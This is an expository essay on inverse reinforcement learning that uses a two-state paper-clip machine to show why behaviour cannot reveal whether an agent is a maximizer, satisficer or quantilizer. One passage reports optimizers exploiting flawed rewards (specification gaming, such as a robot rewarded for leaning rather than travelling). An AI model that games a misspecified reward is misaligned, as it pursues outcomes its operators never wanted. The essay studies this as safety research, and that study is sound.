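# Any policy is optimal for some reward function: what behavior can and cannot show about how an agent optimizes

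## Policies, rewards and mild optimizers

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function that gives situations numerical scores, and an algorithm searches for behavior with a high total score. In IRL, the observer has the behavior but not the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* illustrates it with driving. Nobody can list everything a good driver attends to, or say exactly how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but engineers can easily record people driving and try to infer the reward function from the recordings. Many different reward functions can make the same behavior optimal, so an observer cannot tell from the recordings which one the driver has.

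The same problem affects judgments about restraint. Suppose a machine makes ten paper clips and stops, although it has wire left and nothing prevents it from making more. Its reward may rise with every clip, and it doesn't push for the maximum. Or its reward may peak at exactly ten clips, and it has pushed as hard as it can to reach that peak. The machine's behavior looks the same in both cases, so the stopping alone doesn't show how hard it optimizes.

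### The clip-maker in two states

In standard terms, the environment is a Markov decision process without its reward. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of moving between states under each action. Two states are enough to model the clip-maker. In the state "ten", the agent has ten clips and spare wire. It can stay there or expand, which takes it to "many", where it has an enormous number of clips. Both actions always succeed, and the agent can never leave "many".

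A policy (π) is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The observed policy is to stay. Suppose the observer knows both this policy and the environment perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) make this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* to rule out a shortage of data as the source of any remaining doubt about the agent's goal. An observer who can already predict every action learns nothing by watching longer.

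A reward function (R) gives a number for each state, for each state and action, or for each transition from one state to the next. Which of these it is allowed to depend on matters a good deal. The first two examples depend only on the state. "More clips" gives 1 for each step in "ten" and 2 for each step in "many". "Exactly ten" gives 1 for each step in "ten" and 0 for each step in "many".

The discount factor (γ) is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that, so a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a policy is its expected total discounted reward from a given starting state. An agent that stays in "ten" collects 1 at every step under either reward function, so staying is worth 10. An agent that expands collects 1 for its current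 step in "ten" and the reward of "many" at every later step. Those later steps have a total weight of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Reward function | Value of staying | Value of expanding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| More clips | 10 | 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 | expand |
| Exactly ten | 10 | 1 + 9 × 0 = 1 | stay |

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. The observed agent stays, which is optimal for "exactly ten". For "more clips", the optimal policy is to expand, which would earn the agent 9 more points. Any policy, not just the clip-maker's, is optimal for some reward function.

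The discount factor, γ, also affects which policy is optimal. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) call an agent with γ = 0 "myopic" because only immediate reward counts for it. A myopic clip-maker gets 1 from either staying or expanding, so staying is optimal for it even under "more clips", and its restraint would be due to shortsightedness. Holding γ at 0.9 rules this out, leaving the reward function and how the agent optimizes as possible explanations.

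### What stands between reward and policy

Armstrong and Mindermann use "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward into behavior. A planner is a map from reward functions to policies, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and bias, along with any restraint the agent has. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy form a decomposition of that policy.

A planner maps rewards to policies. A maximizer is an agent whose planner returns an optimal policy for every reward, including rewards the agent does not have. The same maximizer would stay if its reward were "exactly ten" and expand if its reward were "more clips".

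A mild optimizer is an agent whose planner deliberately stops short of the best available result for its reward. A clip-maker that fails to expand only because it can't work out how is incompetent rather than mild, and with a better computer it would expand. Of the several mild planners people have proposed, the satisficer and the quantilizer are the most clearly defined, and they address rather different worries.

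### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. The idea comes from the economist Herbert Simon. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come in one after another, and the seller takes the first that is good enough, without waiting to see if a better one follows. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon defined satisficing as stopping the search as soon as an option meets one's level of aspiration.

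If the clip-maker's reward is "more clips" and its threshold is 8, both staying (worth 10) and expanding (worth 19) clear the threshold. A satisficer takes whichever it considers first. If that is staying, it ends up 9 points short of the maximum. Simon noticed the same dependence on order in chess. A player who finds one forced mate plays it without looking for another, so predicting which mate requires a theory of the order in which players examine moves. The house seller is easier to predict only because the offers arrive in a fixed order.

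Simon proposed satisficing because maximizing requires more knowledge and computation than a finite mind can manage. In the classical theory, a chooser must know all the alternatives, work out the consequences of each, and rank them on a single scale. In two middle-game chess positions that Simon examined, a sequence of sixteen moves allowed about 10²⁴ legal variations, but looking for a good move instead of the best one cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. Because this restraint comes from a lack of computing power, it is weak evidence of what the same chooser would do with more.

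Simon's own mathematics also shows how close satisficing can be to maximizing. In one simplification, he replaces the range of pay-offs with two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. A seller who takes $16,000 gets less than the maximum in dollars but does as well as possible on the two-valued scale. In later work, Simon took search costs into account and granted that, in the long run, a satisficer whose aspirations adapt to experience might choose exactly as an optimizer would.

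Economic data did not separate the two theories either. Demand curves slope downward, as they would if consumers maximized utility, but the economist Gary Becker had pointed out that many other decision rules, some of them highly irrational, produce the same slope. Simon doubted that anyone had found aggregate data that only a maximizing theory could explain. He proposed studying how people make decisions, second by second if necessary, as well as what they decide.

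### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in *Quantilizers* (2016) to address a worry that is almost the reverse of Simon's, that an agent has plenty of computing power but its reward function leaves something out. The abstract appears in *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked. Her example is a maximizer that has the task of making money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. The operators care about crashes but left them out of the reward function, and the harder the agent optimizes that function, the more likely it is to find a strategy they would hate.

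A quantilizer samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, ranked by reward. The base distribution might be the probability that a person would take each action. Suppose there are ten equally likely actions and q = 0.2. The quantilizer takes each of the top two actions with probability 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and never takes the other eight. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward 0 it approaches a maximizer over the actions with nonzero base probability.

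Dividing by q also gives the safety guarantee. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. So for any harm that the reward function leaves out, if it is measured on a nonnegative scale, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or five times for q = 0.2 and ten times for q = 0.1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drawing from a big heap of apples with one rotten one. A random draw is very likely safe, whereas a hard search by a faulty criterion might turn up only bad apples.

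The guarantee still allows the clip-maker to become likely to expand over repeated choices. Suppose its human operators, when in "ten", would expand 5% of the time. With "more clips" as the reward and q = 0.2, expanding ranks first and gets probability 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, and staying gets the remaining 0.75. If the agent draws a new action at every step, its chance of still being in "ten" after ten draws is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, compared with about 60% for the operators. MIRI lists poor behavior in repeated games and heavy dependence on the choice of base distribution among the design's known weaknesses.

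Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a reward that only roughly matched the real aim. In one, a hopping robot got reward for leaning forward when the aim was to travel. Full optimizers exploited the flawed reward in all three tasks and did worse at the real aim than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation of human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. Much of the benefit seems to come from staying close to what people do. Carey also showed that quantilization has the best available guarantee when the stated reward overestimates how good actions are, but that either imitation or full optimization has a better one when the stated reward underestimates them.

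Taylor's design also answers an old objection to satisficers. Building a maximizer to do the work is a very effective way to meet a threshold, so nothing in a satisficer's planner rules it out. A quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is rare in its base distribution. Work on mild designs has continued since. For instance, *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* presents the SatisfIA project, whose agents meet constraints called aspirations and have no objective to maximize.

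### Behaving mildly and being mild

These definitions let us distinguish three claims that people often confuse: that the agent behaved mildly, that it will behave mildly, and that its planner is mild.

The clip-maker behaved mildly, since it could have expanded and did not. An observer judges this by counting clips or wire and finding that the agent used little of what was available. That measure is not the agent's own reward, and if the reward was for making exactly ten clips, the agent fully maximized it.

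The claim that the agent will behave mildly is a prediction. It is safe inside the two-state environment, where the observer knows that the policy is to stay, but a small change to the environment makes it uncertain again. Suppose the machine's counter is only 99% reliable, and the spare wire could be used to build a better one. A maximizer of "exactly ten" now has a reason to use the wire, since a 99.99% chance of having exactly ten clips beats a 99% chance. Unless its reward function penalizes using wire, it will keep building counters as long as each new one raises that chance. A satisficer that accepts a 95% chance has no need to start, although its behavior before the change was just as mild as the maximizer's.

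Calling a planner mild is a claim about what the agent would do with other reward functions. A single policy is very little evidence for that claim, because it shows the planner's output for only one reward function, and the observer does not know which. The policy "stay" could come from a maximizer with the reward "exactly ten", or from a satisficer with the reward "more clips" and a threshold of 8 that considers staying first. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone cannot identify the right decomposition. A mild planner does not guarantee mild behavior either, since the quantilizer has a mild planner and will probably have expanded within a few steps.

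Someone who only wants to know whether the wire is safe can ignore the planner, as long as the environment and the reward stay the same. Even a maximizer can be safe if its reward is harmless. Designers care about the planner because they expect to get the reward wrong. If an engineer means to install "exactly ten" but installs "more clips" by mistake, the maximizer expands at the next step. The satisficer that considers staying first will stay, because staying is worth 10 and its threshold is 8.

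## Building a reward that makes any given policy optimal

The reward "exactly ten" makes stopping at ten clips optimal, but finding it took a guess about the machine's possible purpose. An observer can avoid guessing by using simple recipes that turn any policy into a reward function under which that policy is optimal. Most of these recipes require no knowledge of how the environment behaves.

### A reward that never varies

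The simplest way is to give the agent the same reward, c, at every step, whatever it does. Every policy then has the same total discounted reward, c/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal.

With c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the clip-maker gets 10 by staying and 1 + 9 = 10 by expanding. The quantilizer, which expands with probability 0.25, also gets 10.

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe the constant reward as a pathological case. They credit Stuart Russell with observing in 1998 that the problem of recovering a reward is ill-posed even with perfect information about optimal behavior. The constant reward makes the observed policy optimal only by making every policy optimal, so a stricter observer would ask for a reward under which the observed policy is the only optimal one.

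### Paying the agent for what it does anyway

It is easy to build a reward that makes a policy π optimal if π is deterministic, meaning that it picks a single action in each state. Armstrong and Mindermann define a policy-copying reward, R_π, that depends on the state and the action. It equals 1 when the agent takes the action that π takes in that state, and 0 otherwise.

The policy π is optimal for R_π because it earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step from every starting state, which gives it the highest possible discounted return, 1/(1 − γ). Any different policy takes some other action with probability p > 0 in at least one state. If it starts there, its expected reward on the first step is 1 − p. Even if it earns 1 at every later step, its expected return is p below the maximum, so π is the only optimal policy.

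The proof doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, and it works for any γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. The same R_π therefore makes π uniquely optimal in every environment with those states and actions.

For the clip-maker, R_π gives a reward of 1 for staying in "ten", 0 for expanding, and 1 for waiting in "many", the only action available there. Staying is worth 10 and expanding is worth 0 + 9 = 9, whereas expanding was worth only 1 under "exactly ten". Both rewards make staying the only optimal policy, but they differ in how much worse expanding is. Under R_π, the agent loses reward only at the step where it departs from the policy, then receives reward again for following the policy from the state it has reached.

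Uniqueness here depends on comparing policies from every starting state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) compares them from one fixed start instead, and then two different policies can earn the same amount under every reward function. Suppose "many" had a second action, melting the clips down, and the machine always started in "ten". A machine that stays in "ten" and would wait in "many" earns the same reward as one that stays in "ten" and would melt the clips, because neither ever reaches "many".

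If the agent can end the process, giving 1 for the policy's actions and 0 for all others can fail to make the policy optimal. Suppose the clip-maker's policy is to switch itself off at ten clips, after which no reward arrives. Switching off earns 1 in total, whereas expanding earns 0 at first and then 1 per step for waiting in "many", which comes to 9, so expanding is optimal. The proof in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) avoids this problem by using 0 for the policy's actions and −1 for all others. Switching off then earns 0, the highest possible total, and expanding earns −1. If the agent acts forever, this reward is just R_π with 1 subtracted at every step, so the same policies are optimal under both.

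### Policies that remember

A machine might also stay for 99 steps and expand on the hundredth. It then does different things in the same state, so no reward that depends only on "ten" and the action can make its policy uniquely optimal. We can fix this by redefining the state as the whole history of states and actions so far. The policy is then a rule from states to actions again, and R_π applies as before. There are now infinitely many states, but the proof does not require a finite number.

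Often the state needs to include only a small piece of the history. Abel and colleagues consider an agent on a grid whose task is to always move in the same direction. If the state is only the agent's location, a reward that makes "always up" and "always left" both optimal also makes it optimal to go up from one square and left from the next, since each move is optimal where the agent makes it. If the state also includes the previous move, we can reward the agent for repeating it.

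*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes training a model of the user's intentions from feedback and using it to reward an agent. It uses a version of this construction to argue that a good enough reward could prevent every kind of misspecified goal. Let H be the set of all histories that count as aligned behavior. Every few steps, the agent gets a reward if and only if its history so far is in H. If some policy can guarantee that the history stays in H, an optimal agent will keep it there. This helps a designer, because some reward produces whatever behavior they want, though it doesn't show that a model can learn that reward from a reasonable amount of data. It also makes it harder for an observer to work backwards from an agent's behavior to its reward.

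### Policies that randomize

The quantilizer is harder to rationalize because it is designed to randomize among actions. Suppose some reward makes a randomized policy optimal. The policy's value in a state is a weighted average of the values of the actions it uses there. This average can equal the highest value only if every action with nonzero weight has that value. So the actions must all tie for best, and any other weighting of them is also optimal.

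*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if there is a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies that use only those actions. Such a reward can give 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others. No reward can therefore make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be equally good.

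The same goes for the quantilizer that expands with probability 0.25. Any reward that makes its policy optimal must value staying and expanding equally. Staying forever, expanding at once, and expanding 5% of the time like the human operators are then optimal too, so the reward doesn't explain why the probability is 0.25. The mixture isn't optimal under "more clips" or "exactly ten", since each makes one option strictly better than the other.

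With more actions, a reward can explain slightly more. In Carey's formal definition, the action at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. With ten equally likely actions and q = 0.25, the top two actions get 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 each, the third gets the remaining 0.2, and the other seven get nothing. A reward of 0 for the top three and −1 for the rest explains why the agent avoids those seven, but not why it chooses among the top three with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

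### Adding a bonus for randomness

A mixture of actions can be uniquely best only if the agent gains something by mixing. The usual way to provide that gain is a bonus for entropy, which measures how random a choice is. The entropy of a policy in a state is −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions, with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one action is certain and log 2 (about 0.69) for a fair coin flip between two actions.

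At each step the agent gets its reward plus λ times the entropy of its action probabilities, where λ > 0 is the temperature. The policy with the highest expected discounted total is soft-optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and following the soft-optimal policy afterwards. The soft-optimal probability of a in s is then proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). A high temperature makes these probabilities more even, and as λ goes to 0 the agent approaches one that maximizes reward alone.

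Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues shows how to rationalize a policy in this setting. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability in every state, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then exactly one reward function makes π soft-optimal with value v(s) from each state s:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the places where action a might lead.

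The case v = 0 has a short proof. The reward is now just λ log π(a|s), so actions that π takes often cost little and actions it rarely takes cost a lot. Suppose the agent follows some policy μ. Its expected payoff for one step in state s, including the entropy bonus, is

λ Σ μ(a|s) [log π(a|s) − log μ(a|s)] = λ Σ μ(a|s) log [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)]

where the sum runs over the actions that μ uses. The logarithm of a positive number x is never more than x − 1, and equals it only when x = 1. So the payoff is at most λ Σ [π(a|s) − μ(a|s)]. The probabilities under μ add up to 1, and those under π add up to at most 1, so this bound is never positive. If μ is the same as π, every logarithm is log 1 and the payoff is exactly 0. If μ differs from π in some state, its payoff there is negative. So π gets a total of 0 from every state, and every other policy gets less from at least one state.

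Other choices of v add v(s) − γE[v(s′)] to the reward at each step. Over a whole run, these terms cancel except for the v of the starting state, because each step subtracts the discounted v of the next state and the following step adds it back. The remaining term is the same for every policy, so π is still the unique optimal policy, and its value is now v. Each v gives exactly one such reward, because π and v together determine Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and subtracting the discounted expected value of the next state gives R. But many choices of v are possible, so many rewards are consistent with what the observer sees.

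### The quantilizer as a soft maximizer

The theorem applies to the quantilizer that expands with probability 0.25. With v = 0 and λ = 1, the reward in "ten" is log 0.75 = −0.29 for staying and log 0.25 = −1.39 for expanding. The quantilizer always waits in "many", so the reward for waiting there is log 1 = 0. The table compares four policies under this reward, with γ = 0.9.

| Chance of expanding | Average reward per step in "ten" | Entropy bonus | Sum | Discounted total |
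|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (the quantilizer) | −0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% (the operators) | −0.34 | 0.20 | −0.14 | −0.99 |
| 0% | −0.29 | 0 | −0.29 | −2.88 |
| 100% | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 | −1.39 |

A soft maximizer of the log-probability reward behaves exactly like the quantilizer, but the reward reverses the quantilizer's preferences. The quantilizer ranks expanding first, and it usually stays only because its design keeps it close to what people do. The reward represents that limit as a preference by scoring expanding lower than staying.

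A different v and λ give a reward that favors expanding. If λ is about 6.04, v("ten") is about 27.4 and v("many") is 20, the formula gives the reward "more clips" itself, which is 1 for either action in "ten" and 2 for each step in "many". A soft maximizer with this reward and temperature also expands with probability 0.25. It values the extra clips, but it would have no choices left to make in "many", so it would earn no more entropy bonus. Even an observer who knows the policy perfectly can't distinguish between this agent, the one that dislikes expanding, and the quantilizer.

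The theorem doesn't cover policies that give any action zero probability, because log 0 is minus infinity. This excludes the clip-maker that always stays and the ten-action quantilizer that never takes its bottom seven actions. With finite rewards, a soft-optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability, so it can approach these policies but never match them.

We can treat a clip-maker that never expands as the limit of one that expands with a tiny probability ε, and there are two ways to take that limit. If the temperature λ stays at 1, the reward for expanding is log ε, which is −6.9 for a chance of one in a thousand and −13.8 for one in a million, and it falls without bound as ε shrinks. If λ instead falls with ε, according to λ = 1/log(1/ε), the reward for expanding is always −1 and the reward for staying goes to 0. In the limit, this gives the same 0-and-−1 reward as before, and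 the agent is an ordinary maximizer.

In the ten-action quantilizer example, the rewards of the top three actions are λ log 0.4, λ log 0.4 and λ log 0.2, which all shrink to 0 as the temperature λ does. In the limit, the three actions are tied, so the agent may take them in any proportions. Holding λ fixed keeps the proportions, but then the rewards for the other seven actions have to fall without limit. So an ordinary maximizer could behave like a quantilizer only by happening to break ties in the right proportions, and a soft maximizer could do so only approximately if the quantilizer gives any action zero probability.

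### Predicting from a copied reward

The recipes work for every policy, so the existence of a reward that makes the clip-maker's policy optimal is not evidence that the clip-maker is maximizing. Such a reward also exists for a satisficer or a jammed machine, and we can know this before observing any behavior.

R_π adds no information to the policy, so it isn't useful. Writing it down requires knowing what π does in every state, and π can be recovered from it by finding the action with reward 1 in each state. Maximizing it doesn't require foresight either. Armstrong and Mindermann reproduce the policy by pairing R_π with a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The log-probability reward is a similar table, with log-probabilities as its entries. Neither reward compresses the policy, although rewards are usually much shorter than the policies they produce. That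 brevity is one reason people want to infer rewards instead of simply imitating behavior.

Another reason is prediction. Cao and colleagues cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the government changes its policies, so patterns in their past decisions are a poor guide to what they will do after the change. To predict that, an economist needs to know what people are trying to achieve, and a reward that merely fits their past decisions is not enough.

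Suppose someone crosses the clip-maker's wires, so that "stay" makes it expand and "expand" makes it stay. A maximizer of "exactly ten" that knows about the change switches to "expand" and keeps its ten clips. A maximizer of R_π goes on issuing "stay" and ends up in "many". Both rewards fitted the machine's behavior perfectly before the change, but the prediction from R_π is just the assumption that the policy will stay the same.

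If the change introduces a new action, an observer can't use R_π to predict whether the machine will take it. Suppose the machine has the unreliable counter again, but can now use spare wire to build a better one. A maximizer of "exactly ten" would build it. R_π has no entry for building, and the observer couldn't fill one in without already knowing whether the machine builds the counter.

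## The rewards consistent with an optimal agent in one environment

Every policy is optimal for some reward, so an observer learns only by ruling rewards out, not by finding one that fits. Suppose the observer knows that the clip-maker is a maximizer and knows its policy and environment perfectly. The observer can then rule out "more clips" if the reward can depend only on the state, but can rule out surprisingly little if the reward can also depend on the action.

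### The condition for state-only rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized all the rewards that depend only on the state and make a given policy optimal.

Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes action a in every state, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let P_π be the same matrix for the observed policy. Let R be the vector of state rewards and V the vector of state values under the policy. The value of a state is its own reward plus the expected value of the next state under the policy, discounted by γ, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

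Now suppose the agent takes some other action a once and then returns to its policy. This is worth R + γP_aV. A policy is optimal if and only if no single departure of this kind is worth more in any state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from this fact. R appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, and so does γ if it is above 0. What remains is P_πV ≥ P_aV, or

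(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

where the inequality must hold in each state separately. It compares the place where the policy's next step leads, on average, with the place where a different action would lead. It values both places as if the agent followed its policy from then on. The reward of the current state doesn't matter, because the agent gets it whatever it does next.

The clip-maker stays where it is in both states, so P_π is the identity matrix and, with γ = 0.9, (I − γP_π)⁻¹ multiplies every reward by 10. Expanding leads from "ten" to "many", so the condition in "ten" is 10[R(ten) − R(many)] ≥ 0. The state "many" adds no condition because the agent has no choice there. The observer therefore learns only that R(ten) ≥ R(many). The "exactly ten" reward satisfies this condition, as do a constant reward and a reward of 1 in "ten" and 0.99 in "many", but the "more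 clips" reward does not.

### Picking one reward from the set

Ng and Russell wanted their algorithm to return a single reward, so they added rules for choosing one. Under the maximum-margin rule, the algorithm picks the reward with the largest gap between the value of the policy's action and the value of the next-best action, summed over all states. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 multiplies its gaps by 1,000, so the rule needs a limit on the size of rewards. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this limit and a second rule, a penalty on the size of the rewards that favors a reward of zero in most states.

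Suppose the observer allows rewards between −1 and 1. The clip-maker's gap is proportional to R(ten) − R(many), so the maximum-margin rule returns 1 for "ten" and −1 for "many". This reward penalizes having many clips as heavily as the scale permits. If the observer allows only rewards between 0 and 1, the same rule returns "exactly ten", under which extra clips are worthless but not penalized. The machine's behavior is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the observer's choice of scale.

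The penalty doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. Measured as in the condition above, the gap grows by 10 for each unit of reward in "ten" or of negative reward in "many". A penalty of less than 10 per unit therefore leaves the best rewards unchanged, and a penalty of more than 10 makes the best reward zero everywhere.

Ng and Russell's abstract calls these rules "natural heuristics", which seems right. The Indian Institute of Science lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents maximum margin as one of several secondary objectives that different studies impose, depending on the application, to get a unique answer. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report a result by Ramachandran and Amir that makes the assumption behind maximum margin explicit. The algorithm returns the most probable reward for an observer who starts with a Laplacian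 prior, a probability distribution that peaks sharply at zero and so favors sparse rewards.

Rawat and Rust also relay Ziebart and colleagues' objection that a margin rule requires the observed behavior to beat every alternative by a fixed amount, even though real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor. Under such a rule, any act of restraint implies a strong preference for restraint. A machine that is almost indifferent between making ten clips and making many gets the same inferred reward as one that would work hard to avoid making an eleventh.

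### A price on the step

The conclusion that R(ten) ≥ R(many) depends on the assumption that reward is a function of the state alone. Suppose instead that the clip-maker gets 10 for each step it stays in "ten", −801 for the step on which it expands, and 100 for each step in "many". Staying forever is worth 10 × 10 = 100 and expanding is worth −801 + 9 × 100 = 99, so the maximizer stays.

We can call this the toll reward. Under it, "many" is ten times as good per step as "ten", and the agent doesn't expand only because the toll is slightly too high. If the toll were 799 instead of 801, expanding would be worth 101 and the agent would expand immediately. But in the original environment, it behaves exactly like a maximizer of "exactly ten", which gains nothing from extra clips.

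For rewards that depend on the action, the condition for staying is

10 R(ten, stay) ≥ R(ten, expand) + 9 R(many)

This is one inequality for three unknown numbers. Whatever R(many) is, a low enough R(ten, expand) satisfies it. If the two rewards in "ten" must be equal, the inequality reduces to R(ten) ≥ R(many) again. So the observer's conclusion that the machine doesn't prefer "many" depends partly on the machine's behavior and partly on the assumption that the reward in a state doesn't depend on the action taken there.

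### Every reward that fits an optimal policy

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much ambiguity about a reward remains when it can depend on the state, the action and the next state. An optimal policy identifies the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, which are all the changes to a reward that keep the same actions optimal in every state.

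The rewards consistent with an optimal agent can be constructed from any choice of a number Ψ(s) for each state s, which becomes the state's new value. Each optimal action in s has an expected reward equal to Ψ(s) minus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state. Every other action can have any expected reward below the amount this formula gives for it. The best an agent can then get from s is Ψ(s), and it gets this only by taking one of the original optimal actions.

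This recipe gives the toll reward when Ψ(ten) = 100 and Ψ(many) = 1,000. Staying must then earn 100 − 0.9 × 100 = 10, and waiting in "many" must earn 1,000 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 100. Expanding can earn anything below 100 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −800. The recipe can also give "exactly ten" when Ψ(ten) = 10 and Ψ(many) = 0. Since Ψ is arbitrary, knowing an optimal policy exactly does not determine the value of any state.

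The theorem assumes that the agent takes each of its optimal actions at least some of the time, so any action it never takes is strictly worse. If an agent instead breaks ties by always making the same choice, its behavior reveals less about its reward. For example, a clip-maker that breaks ties this way might have a constant reward, under which making clips is no better than any other action.

This ambiguity doesn't matter for computing an optimal policy in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit have the same optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues judge each kind of data by how it will be used, and optimal behavior is sufficient for this use but not for finding out why a machine stops at ten.

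### What occasional mistakes reveal

An agent that sometimes takes the worse action reveals more about its reward, provided the observer knows how the chance of an error depends on how much value it loses. Skalse and colleagues consider two such agents. The soft-optimal agent gets a bonus for the entropy of its choices. The Boltzmann-rational agent picks an action with probability proportional to exp(A/λ), where λ is again a temperature and A is the action's advantage, which is its value minus the best action's value if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

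With λ = 1, a Boltzmann-rational clip-maker expands only about once in 8,100 choices under "exactly ten", because expanding lowers its reward by 9 points. Under the toll reward, expanding lowers its reward by only 1 point, so it expands 27% of the time. An observer who knows the temperature can therefore distinguish two rewards that would produce the same behavior in a perfect maximizer.

But the observer still can't tell where the 9 points come from. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to a reward, which is called potential shaping, doesn't change the optimal policies for any function Φ of the state. The added terms cancel over a whole run, just as the v terms did in the formula for soft-optimal policies, and leave only −Φ(starting state).

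Let Φ be 0 in "ten" and −1,000 in "many", and apply it to "exactly ten". The reward for staying remains 1, the reward for expanding becomes 1 − 900 = −899, and the reward for each step in "many" becomes 0 − 900 + 1,000 = 100. Staying is still worth 10, and expanding is still worth −899 + 900 = 1. The gap is still 9, so a Boltzmann-rational agent makes the same mistakes at the same rate, even though the value of being in "many" has risen from 0 to 1,000.

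Skalse and colleagues prove that potential shaping and one other kind of change, S′-redistribution, account for all the ambiguity for both kinds of agent. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose expanding worked only half the time. A reward of 1 for trying would then be equivalent to 21 for a success and −19 for a failure. The reward for an impossible outcome can take any value. In the original environment, staying in "ten" never leads to "many", so an enormous reward for that transition would have no effect, but it could have a large effect if the environment changed.

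If rewards depend only on the state and action, S′-redistribution disappears and only shaping remains. Cao and colleagues' formula leaves the same freedom, since choosing a value v(s) for each state amounts to choosing a potential.

Restricting rewards to the state alone can remove even that ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the condition for identifying a soft-optimal agent's state-only reward up to an added constant, which is that only a constant potential can turn one state-only reward into another. The clip-maker's environment meets this condition because staying and expanding lead to different states.

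The calculation is short. Let p be the probability of expanding. For a soft-optimal policy, λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For staying, this gives V(ten) = 10R(ten) − 10λ log(1 − p). The difference between staying and expanding gives 0.9[V(ten) − V(many)] = λ log[(1 − p)/p]. Since V(many) = 10R(many), we get

R(many) − R(ten) = (λ/9)[log p − 10 log(1 − p)]

For p = 0.25, the difference is 0.166λ, so this agent prefers "many" whatever its temperature. For p = 0.05, it is −0.276λ, so an agent that expands as rarely as the human operators do prefers "ten". The preference switches at about p = 0.165. This is well below 0.5 because staying keeps the choice open, and an agent that values randomness gains from still having choices to make.

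So observers can recover something about an agent's goal from its behavior, but only by making the strong assumptions that the agent is soft-optimal and that its actions carry no reward or penalty of their own. Kang reaches a similar conclusion about adversarial IRL, a method that trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's behavior from a learner's and is meant to separate the expert's reward from a shaping term. Even if training succeeds perfectly in a deterministic environment, the classifier yields only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. Splitting that into reward and shaping requires further restrictions, including a state-only reward.

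### States that the agent never visits

So far the observer has known the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never visits. Recordings of the agent's behavior leave that part out. For example, if a clip-maker starts in "ten" and always stays there, a recording won't show what it would do in "many".

Suppose that in "many" the machine could either wait or melt the extra clips down and return to "ten", and that its reward depends only on the state. If it would wait, Ng and Russell's condition, applied to both states, requires R(ten) ≥ R(many) and R(many) ≥ R(ten), so the machine must be indifferent. If it would melt the clips, the condition requires only the first inequality, and "ten" could be much better. Recordings of the machine staying in "ten" fit both possibilities, so the observer can't tell from them whether the machine avoids extra clips or is indifferent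 to them.

Skalse and colleagues show that, for an optimal agent, rewards in unvisited states are almost unconstrained. They can take any values that don't make entering those states worthwhile, so a high reward there requires a large enough penalty for entering. Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents eventually try every action, so an observer with unlimited recordings can learn their policies in every state they can reach. For these agents, having recordings instead of the full policy adds ambiguity only about rewards that no run from the start could collect.

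### Comparisons of trajectories

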